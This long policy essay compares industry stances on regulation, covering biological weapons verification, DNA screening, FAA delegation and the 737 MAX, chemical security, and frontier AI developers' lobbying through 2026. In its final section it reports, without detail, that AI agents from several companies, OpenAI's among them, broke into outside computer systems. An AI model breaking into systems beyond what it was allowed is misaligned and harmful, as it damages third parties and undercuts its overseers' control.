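
### The draft protocol

In April 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, put forward a 210-page compromise text. According to Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, the text's three main elements were declarations, routine visits and investigations.

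A company that made anthrax vaccine, for example, would have had to declare its plant. International inspectors could then have visited even without evidence of wrongdoing. Another country could also have asked for an investigation at short notice if it suspected the company of making weapons or if people nearby caught anthrax.

Governments disagreed most about the routine visits. In 1998 Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year, shared equally among five groups of countries. Many developing countries wanted each country's share to depend on how many plants it declared, which would have sent most inspectors to the West. The United States and Japan opposed random visits entirely.

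According to Tucker, the protocol's designers wanted to make laboratories and factories open enough that a government would find it harder to hide weapons work in them. They did not expect to detect violations as reliably as nuclear or chemical inspectors do.

### Why biology is harder to check

The IAEA can keep accounts of uranium because uranium doesn't reproduce. Under good conditions, some bacteria divide every 30 minutes, so in 20 hours one cell can become

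2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion cells

which weigh about a gram. Ten more divisions, taking five hours, would produce about a kilogram if the bacteria had enough food and space. An inspector who counted every vial in a laboratory would therefore learn little about how much the laboratory could have a week later.

A useful arsenal of chemical weapons takes tonnes of poison and a large factory. A few kilograms of dried anthrax would be enough for an effective weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce that in weeks, according to *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998). Companies use the same kind of equipment to make vaccines, antibiotics, yogurt and beer.

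Even if inspectors find a deadly substance, that may not prove a company is making weapons. To make a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a company produces a large quantity of the toxin and neutralises it with formaldehyde late in the process. An inspector who arrived before that step would find a potential weapon in a legitimate vaccine factory. The treaty allows such work for peaceful purposes, so the inspector would have to judge what the company intended.

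Dishonest operators could also destroy the evidence of a weapon agent within a few hours. Advanced plants clean their tanks and pipes with hot water and germ-killing chemicals, which could remove every trace of the agent.

Evidence of a weapons program is harder to remove from paperwork than from a production site. UN inspectors in Iraq, who had far more power than a treaty would give them, found that the country could not account for 17 tons of imported growth medium, the food in which bacteria multiply. They inferred that someone had probably been growing large quantities of bacteria, although they could not count them.

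Biotechnology companies' secrets can also be harder to protect during an inspection. A chemical company can cover a control panel while an inspector samples its product, but in a biotechnology plant the secret may be in the organism that makes the product, and anyone who takes a few living cells may be able to grow more. Tucker cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin.

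### What the drug makers wanted

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main lobby for American drug companies, endorsed the treaty's goals in May 1996 but wanted strict terms for inspections. Inspectors would be able to visit a plant only after another country had accused it of a violation and three-quarters of the new organisation's governing council had approved the visit. The company would have the final say on what information was confidential.

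PhRMA's voting rule would have made investigations much harder to start than they are under the chemical treaty, where three-quarters of the council must vote to stop one. The chemical treaty's council has 41 members, so 31 must vote against an inspection to stop it. On a council of the same size, PhRMA's rule would have required 31 votes in favour, so 11 countries could have blocked an inspection by abstaining.

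Drug companies worried about their reputations as well as their secrets, since a false accusation of making germ weapons could do lasting damage. When the US government proposed compulsory visits to clear up errors in declarations, PhRMA's Gillian Woollett objected that a country requesting a visit should first have to show a legitimate case. PhRMA also feared that hostile governments would use the visits for harassment or espionage.

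A visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana had made the industry more wary. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia had agreed to open sites to one another, mainly so that the Americans and British could check whether the Soviet programme had ended. Russian officials visited the Pfizer plant in February 1994, and the State Department coordinated the visit badly. Russia kept American and British visitors out of suspicious areas at its own sites. The arrangement achieved little, and the three governments had abandoned it by 1996.

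By 2000 PhRMA had softened its position slightly. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues), members of a PhRMA committee and scientists who favoured stronger verification set out what they agreed on. PhRMA accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but still rejected routine visits. Both groups wanted American law to let a plant's managers, not government officials, decide what inspectors could see.

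PhRMA assumed that nobody would ever find good grounds to investigate a legitimate drug factory. It therefore accepted inspections that required such grounds, since its members didn't expect to receive any, but rejected the kind they did expect.

### Who was responsible for the failure

The American government had no agreed position for the first three years of the talks. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted weaker inspections, while the White House's National Security Council wanted stronger ones. Senior officials reached a compromise in January 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq over its weapons, without consulting PhRMA. The compromise ruled out random visits and required a simple majority of the treaty's executive council to approve an investigation.

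After President George W. Bush took office in 2001, officials reviewed Tóth's text and found 37 serious problems. According to CSIS, they rejected it, arguing that such inspections could not establish whether a country was obeying the treaty and would expose military and commercial secrets. They also said that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment.

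Drug companies contributed to the first two problems by demanding limits on inspectors' access. These limits would have protected the companies' secrets, but they helped to weaken the draft because inspectors would have been less likely to find anything. Officials could then reject the inspections as ineffective.

The government still bears most of the responsibility. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence research that they did not want foreign inspectors to see. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American researchers had built a small bomb designed to spread germs. The government said the bomb was only for defensive research, but an inspector might well have asked for proof. The objection about export controls had little to do with trade secrets. The government was also responsible for deciding how far to give way to the industry.

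The government also passed up the chance to find out whether the industry's fears were justified. A 1999 law required trial inspections at companies, universities and government sites. According to CSIS, both the Clinton and Bush administrations ignored it.

The protocol might have failed even with American support. Russia and China wanted tighter limits on inspectors' access, and several developing countries wanted an end to export controls among the treaty's members. In November 1998 the draft contained 3,200 disputed passages, and all 56 countries in the talks had to agree before they could adopt it.

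### Could the inspections have worked?

Several other governments thought the 2001 draft, though flawed, struck a reasonable balance between inspection and secrecy. Some wanted to adopt it without the United States, but Tóth decided this made no sense because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

Some people in the American industry also believed that inspections could work. In 2004 CSIS brought together 14 experts, nearly all from drug and biotechnology companies, to plan a five-day inspection. Inspectors would tour the plant, check the labels on its stored microbes and take a sample of the finished product. They would then compare records, equipment and staff interviews, looking for anything that didn't fit the plant's stated business. A company that claimed to make animal feed, for example, would have to explain why its plant needed the ventilation of a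 high-security laboratory. Companies could black out confidential information unrelated to the treaty.

Drug companies already admit inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the experts counted 16 similarities between FDA inspections and their own plan. They found that their trial inspections would be more demanding only in the size of the visiting group and possibly the length of the stay.

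This is good evidence that companies could tolerate inspections, but weaker evidence that inspections would detect cheating. The experts were proposing their own system, not defending the 2001 draft, and they wanted trials because nobody had tested theirs. One of them, the chemical industry's former representative Will Carpenter, said that monitoring chemical weapons would be 10 to 100 times as hard as monitoring nuclear weapons, and monitoring biological weapons 100 to 1,000 times as hard.

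American and Japanese officials argued that a government would make weapons at a secret site, which visits to declared plants would miss. But the Soviet Union and Iraq both hid weapons work behind apparently commercial activity. Routine visits would have made that riskier, though a careful government could then have moved the work elsewhere. The protocol would probably have made cheating more difficult and expensive without reliably exposing it. Trials could have shown whether that benefit was worth the risk to companies' secrets.

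### One lobby and two treaties

PhRMA supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, a year after setting out its terms for biological inspections. The Biotechnology Industry Organization also supported the convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of a White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

PhRMA's support for the chemical treaty cost its members little. The fact sheet put the number of companies most likely to face routine inspections at about 140, and a large proportion of them belonged to the chemical industry's own association. The biological protocol would have made drug factories one of the main targets. It is therefore more useful to compare the drug makers' position in 2001 with that of the chemical makers in 1997, using the conditions of acceptance:

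| Condition | Chemical makers, 1997 | Drug makers, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| A credible worse alternative | Trade limits if the United States stayed out | None; without a protocol there would be no inspections |
| A shared reputation | Vietnam and Bhopal had damaged it | No comparable scandal; inspections themselves seemed a threat |
| Protected secrets and a hand in the design | They had advised negotiators since 1978 and held seven trials | Officials left them out of the 1998 compromise and held no trials with them |
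| Little commercial stake in what is banned | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence on the state | The government wanted the treaty | The government was divided, then hostile |

Neither industry made money from the weapons in question, so a low commercial stake can't explain why the two behaved differently. Liability relief and advantage over rivals also don't seem to have mattered much to the drug makers.

The deciding factor was probably that companies faced nothing worse if they refused inspections. One expert at CSIS said that companies had "nothing to gain and everything to lose" by hosting a trial inspection. Drug companies show many of their secrets to the FDA because they can't sell a medicine without its approval. A weapons inspector could offer them no such reward. FDA inspectors are also American officials whom the government can prosecute for leaking trade secrets, while a treaty inspector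 might come from a rival's home country.

Drug makers might still have changed their position if the government had consulted them more. Tucker warned in 1998 that the White House had antagonized PhRMA, their trade association, by largely excluding it, whereas years of consultation had turned chemical companies into allies.

### The select agent rules

The federal government inspects American laboratories, though no treaty inspectors visit them. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist connections, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded the next year by ordering controls on the transfer of dangerous germs. After someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possessed such germs.

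The government keeps a list of "select agents", several dozen germs and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register before it can work with one. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access, and the laboratory must keep an inventory, secure its stocks and report any theft, loss or release. Registration lasts up to three years, and inspectors visit before the government renews it. These rules cover a company that grows the anthrax bacterium for a vaccine, but not one that makes insulin with harmless microbes.

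The government can stop work at a laboratory that breaks the rules. In 2007 it suspended select agent research at Texas A&M University after the university failed to report that a researcher had caught brucellosis, a disease on the list. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

The rules work better against outsiders like Harris than against people who already have access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters, though he died before prosecutors could charge him. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years while its staff believed it was dead.

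### Screening orders for DNA

A list of controlled germs is most useful if people can get those germs only from nature or from another laboratory. In 2002 scientists reported building poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have therefore become an important point of control.

Careful DNA suppliers use software to compare each sequence a customer orders with those of dangerous organisms. Many matches are innocent because harmless microbes share genes with deadly ones, so a biologist examines each match. If the match is worrying, the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. It can refuse the order and contact the authorities.

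Several large suppliers agreed on common screening standards in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. But screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two suppliers each sell an order for $100 and spend $90 to make it. If one spends another $5 on screening, its profit falls from $10 to $5. The other can cut its price to $96 and still make $6, while the supplier that screens would make only $1 at that price. The supplier that doesn't screen may also attract customers who dislike delays and questions.

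Some DNA suppliers have asked governments to make screening compulsory so that careful companies aren't undercut. They have a commercial motive, since a rule would cost them less than it would cost competitors who don't yet screen. But the public would benefit too, because one careless supplier can defeat the precautions of all the others. An attack using purchased DNA would also damage the reputation of all suppliers.

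With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A law that only required suppliers to own screening software would not have solved this problem. Regulators would also need to test suppliers with disguised orders.

American policy has relied on the government's power as a research funder. In 2024 the White House adopted a framework under which scientists with federal grants would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The framework would not have covered private buyers without federal money.

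The United States therefore had no law at the start of 2026 requiring every supplier to screen. Early that year Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require screening. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments.

### The treaty talks in 2026

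In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using AI for verification.

The working group has not come close to creating an inspectorate. It held its ninth session in Geneva in August 2026 and adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress on a proposed system for reviewing new science. They remained far apart on export controls, which had also divided the talks in the 1990s. The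 group had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations by December, before the treaty's next review conference in 2027.

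## Industries that asked to be regulated

Like DNA suppliers, companies in other industries have asked for laws that would bind them. They all wanted something they couldn't get without the government. American aviation companies wanted federal safety rules in the 1920s. Chemical makers backed a stricter law on toxic substances in 2016, and have spent more than three years trying to revive a plant-security programme that Congress let expire in 2023.

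### What aviation gained in 1926

Before 1926, Americans could fly passengers without a federal licence. Barnstormers, the pilots who toured the country performing stunts and selling rides, caused 66 percent of fatal accidents in 1924, according to the industry's *Aircraft Year Book*. The industry had a reason to blame them, because many flew cheap aircraft left over from the First World War, and a rule that grounded the worst of these would help manufacturers sell new ones.

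Careful operators still had a problem because nervous passengers couldn't tell a well-maintained aircraft from a dangerous one, and insurers had no official record of which pilots were competent. A government licence would help with both.

The 1926 Air Commerce Act also gave aviation companies practical help. It made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for airways and navigation aids such as beacons, though the FAA notes that it left out airports. Airmail contractors needed lit routes to fly at night, but if one company paid for beacons, its competitors could use them too. EBSCO's *Air Commerce Act Creates a Federal Airways System* links the law to the growth of private airlines as they took over mail routes from the government.

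The industry's request wasn't enough by itself, because some people distrusted federal interference and others wanted to leave the matter to the states. President Coolidge asked a board led by the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation, largely because of a quarrel about military aircraft, and the board supported federal safety rules. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, gives much of the credit for the law to Coolidge's political skill.

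### From a design to a finished aircraft

A new airliner needs a type certificate for its design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply, and the manufacturer then uses calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the design complies. A company that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended certificate, and the review focuses on the changes and whatever they affect. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017, as the twelfth variation on an aircraft it first certified in 1967.

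The production certificate covers the factory. To get one, the manufacturer has to show that it can repeatedly build the approved design, which requires controls on parts, suppliers, tools and inspections.

Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. If a fault is found later, the FAA can order American operators to fix it or ground the whole model.

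The FAA has too few people to do all this checking. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends delegation. The law therefore lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance. Boeing pays these employees, but they legally represent the FAA during the checks.

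The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the present system, in which it authorises a unit inside the company to do this work and supervises that unit. The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 percent of the certification tasks for their own aircraft.

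Delegation makes technical sense because the people who designed a system usually understand it best. But an engineer who delays a certificate also delays sales for the employer that decides on their promotion.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Regulators can't anticipate every danger during certification, so they also need to hear about mistakes that nearly caused an accident. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA.

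The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts can phone whoever filed a report for details before they remove all names. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish the anonymous reports for others to study.

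The FAA doesn't use a report of a mistake to punish the person who sent it. If the agency learns of the mistake another way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

Suppose a pilot briefly flies too low and nobody seems to notice. If she keeps quiet, she has, to use invented numbers, a 2 percent chance of a suspension that would cost her $10,000 in pay, which is an expected loss of $200. If reporting the mistake meant certain suspension, she would lose the full $10,000. If the FAA waives the penalty for pilots who report, a report takes her half an hour and removes the $200 risk. The FAA gives up a punishment it would probably never have imposed and learns about a hazard it would otherwise have missed.

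The number of reports is a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, since people choose whether to file them. Someone also has to act on the reports, and the scheme protects only the people it covers. An engineer who sees a design fault in an unfinished aircraft has more to fear from an employer than from the FAA.

### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could set it off. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

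On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the motor that was forcing the nose down. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out this fix. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft and fought MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

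In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

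The FAA steadily delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, according to an 18-month congressional investigation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing (32 percent), and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 (87 percent).

Boeing's delegates did not reliably tell the FAA what they knew. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would reduce FAA scrutiny and the effect on pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the same problems that later caused the crashes. Boeing did not properly investigate, and the concerns never reached the FAA. In a Boeing survey that November, 39 percent of the delegates said they had experienced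 "undue pressure".

Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a result the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the test.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2021. The inspector general found that Boeing's delegates were not independent enough and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA had also followed the established certification process, the inspector general found, so following the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough to prevent the crashes.

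### What Congress changed and Boeing regained

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who pressure those employees face fines. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before it can delegate their approval. The law protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems, so an engineer who raises concerns, as one did in 2016, now faces less risk.

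The 2020 law required airliners approved after a set deadline to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. In December 2022, at Boeing's request, Congress exempted the two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, but ordered other safety improvements in return.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back the final check on new aircraft and then gradually returned it:

| Date | Who issues the airworthiness certificates |
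|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA, for every new 737 MAX |
| February 2022 | The FAA, for every new 787 as well, because of production faults |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft of both models |
| July 20, 2026 | Boeing, for all new aircraft of both models |

The FAA had tried to return some of this authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the agency had no objective criteria for the decision and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA capped production of the MAX and, as Fortune (2025) reports, later sought $3.1 million in fines over the blowout and other alleged violations.

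The FAA (2026) justified the latest change by saying that eight months of inspections had found similar production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. This is better evidence than three inspections, but Boeing knew the FAA was watching and had a strong reason to do well. The comparison also covered only production, while the MCAS fault was in the design, so an aircraft could have matched the approved design and still had the fault. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authority to do certification work for another three years. The inspector general's recommendation to update the rule for modified aircraft is still open.

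### Chemical makers and the states

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without a safety review. In 1991 a court threw out most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos, and the agency then did little to restrict existing chemicals under the act. States began writing their own rules on substances such as flame retardants.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can change its product to meet a national rule for $10 million. If five states each require a different change costing $4 million, the company will spend $20 million. It could sensibly support a national rule in place of the state ones, even if the national rule is stricter than some of them.

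The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, backed a 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which the House passed by 403 votes to 12. The EPA now has to review existing chemicals and judge their risks without considering the cost of restricting them. It must also decide on a new chemical before a company can sell it. In return, states generally can't add restrictions once the EPA has ruled on a chemical, and they usually have to wait while it studies a high-priority one. Older state rules stayed in force.

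Companies got less uniformity than they wanted, because the EPA has finished its work on only a small fraction of the chemicals in use. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies, describes an "expanding universe" of state rules in *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). Both houses of Congress considered amendments in early 2026. According to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), Congress put them off as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees only until December 11.

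### The security programme companies want back

In 2007 the US government began regulating security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. By 2023 this programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. Each had to write a plan to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the government could order a plant to correct any failings.

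The programme also let companies check their workers against the government's terrorist watchlist, which they can't search themselves. When it ended, it was continuously checking about 500,000 people. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, puts the cost of these checks at about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar a person.

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023). The programme's legal authority then expired. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reports Paul's argument that companies had managed before the programme because they had to insure their plants. Insurance gives a company a reason to protect its own property, but gives less protection to the neighbours, whose losses could far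 exceed the company's assets.

The companies' trade associations have campaigned to bring the programme back. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress must act on chemical security before terrorists do* (2023), a paid appeal, stressed the loss of the watchlist checks. Kelly Murray, the official in charge of chemical security, said in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that companies also supported the programme because steady rules had helped them budget for security. Companies that had already paid for fences and guards had a commercial reason to want competitors to do the same.

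The programme was still lapsed in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. The government offers voluntary help instead, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary version of the watchlist checks. The Department of Homeland Security did not agree, though its officials call the lack of checks a significant risk.

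### Do they get weaker rules?

These laws had force despite industry support, but companies got terms that suited them. Aviation's regulators could ground unlicensed pilots, but they also had a duty to promote the industry until 1996. The chemicals reform gave the EPA more power and the states less. The plant-security programme let companies choose their own precautions, and officials couldn't reject a plan just because it lacked a particular precaution.

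Paul objected that security rules favour big companies that can afford compliance staff, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. That may be true of the paperwork, but it can't explain why companies want the watchlist checks back, since a small company could use them too.

Aviation's safety record is the best argument that a regulator can work closely with an industry and still protect the public. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and only one passenger died in an accident. Regulation isn't the only reason, since airlines also lose customers after a crash. The figure leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in aircraft the FAA had certified. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

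The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's failure on the MAX "regulatory capture". It found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. Manufacturers had also lobbied for the FAA to delegate more work to them, and Congress expanded this delegation 24 days before the Lion Air crash. A shortage of engineers would have forced the FAA to delegate some work anyway, but it doesn't explain why managers overruled the experts they had.

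This looks like weak capture, because the public is still safer with the FAA than without it. Penalties were also small. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 investigations into its failures to fix known problems and related violations. That was about 0.015 percent of its gross profit from 2010 to 2015. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion, but only after the crashes.

Congress could repair the FAA, for example by giving it more engineers of its own. Ending a regime that suits an industry doesn't guarantee a better one. Paul blocked a security programme that the chemical industry liked, and no stricter programme has replaced it.

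## What AI developers have asked for and opposed

Aviation companies asked for federal rules in the 1920s because they wanted something only the government could provide. Frontier AI companies have also asked for regulation since 2023, but several have opposed specific laws. Their requests became more detailed in 2026, after AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems. At the start of December, Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models.

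### Licences for systems nobody had built

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Later that month he and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. They wrote in OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

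OpenAI's founders proposed an international body for superintelligence, by which they meant AI more skilled than human experts in most fields. They wanted weaker AI to stay free of licences and audits, as AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* reported. OpenAI had not built a superintelligence, so the body would have placed no burden on it at the time.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, would cover products OpenAI already sold. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published in June 2023, the company argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The two positions are compatible, but the paper is better evidence of what OpenAI would accept for its own products.

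The first big fight over an American AI law began in 2024, when Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI.

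Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, took a middle position. It asked legislators to limit the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators narrowed the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

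### The campaign to override the states

OpenAI's case for federal rules looked weaker a few months later. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws, and in return offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of binding rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the freeze, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September California adopted SB 53, a milder successor to Wiener's first bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill and OpenAI opposed it.

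Supporters of a federal override had a better argument than the budget bill suggested. A developer releases the same model in every state, so one badly written state law can affect customers everywhere. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by a former White House official, would have states hold off for three years on certain kinds of AI law. In exchange, developers would have to disclose how they test their models and what behaviour they intend, and courts would still hear claims for damages. Chemical makers made a similar trade in 2016, when they accepted a stronger federal regulator in return for limits on the states.

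The Trump administration published a framework for overriding state AI laws in March 2026 (White House, 2026). Build American AI, an industry-backed nonprofit, urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The framework was still a proposal in July.

### From disclosure to a power to stop models

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it did not ask for much more until June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. He thought the evidence changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI could do to computer security.

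Amodei now wanted compulsory outside tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. He compared such models to aircraft, and said later ones might be more like nuclear material and need stricter rules.

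OpenAI was much vaguer that year. At a summit in India in February, Altman called for "something like the IAEA". Hours later the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, described a network of national institutes that would test models and gradually agree on standards. Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation* points out that these institutes only advise, while the IAEA inspects under treaties.

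OpenAI changed course after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 9 it asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before the session ends in December. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the rules would include testing standards, independent assessments, computer security and incident reports. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluation "gates" that a model would have to pass before release.

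OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV. This cost the company less than it might seem. Legislators had already sent all four to the governor, and he signed two of them the same day. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) describes what they do:

- SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent evaluators but doesn't make developers hire one.
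- AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029.
- AB 1864 requires companies that supply synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous sequences.
- SB 1119 requires risk assessments and child-safety audits from operators of companion chatbots.

Only the chatbot bill would make AI companies do much that they could otherwise avoid. OpenAI made a more ambitious request to Congress but didn't name a federal bill.

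Three weeks later OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Signing was consistent with the request for a law. Lehane had written that voluntary standards should add to government oversight rather than replace it, and Amodei had argued that companies should act while they waited for legislation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. But politicians who oppose a law can also use the accord to claim that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Trump dismissed complaints that the accord isn't legally binding, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

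### The statements of November 30

Anthropic and OpenAI published new positions on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities (details in Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Brockman and Altman, names no law or regulator.

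| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a model | A government authority could stop its training, internal use or release | Developers must show adequate safeguards at each capability threshold; the memo doesn't say who decides |
| Speed | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next | Adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence |
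| State laws | Federal law as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas | Supports state laws until Congress acts |
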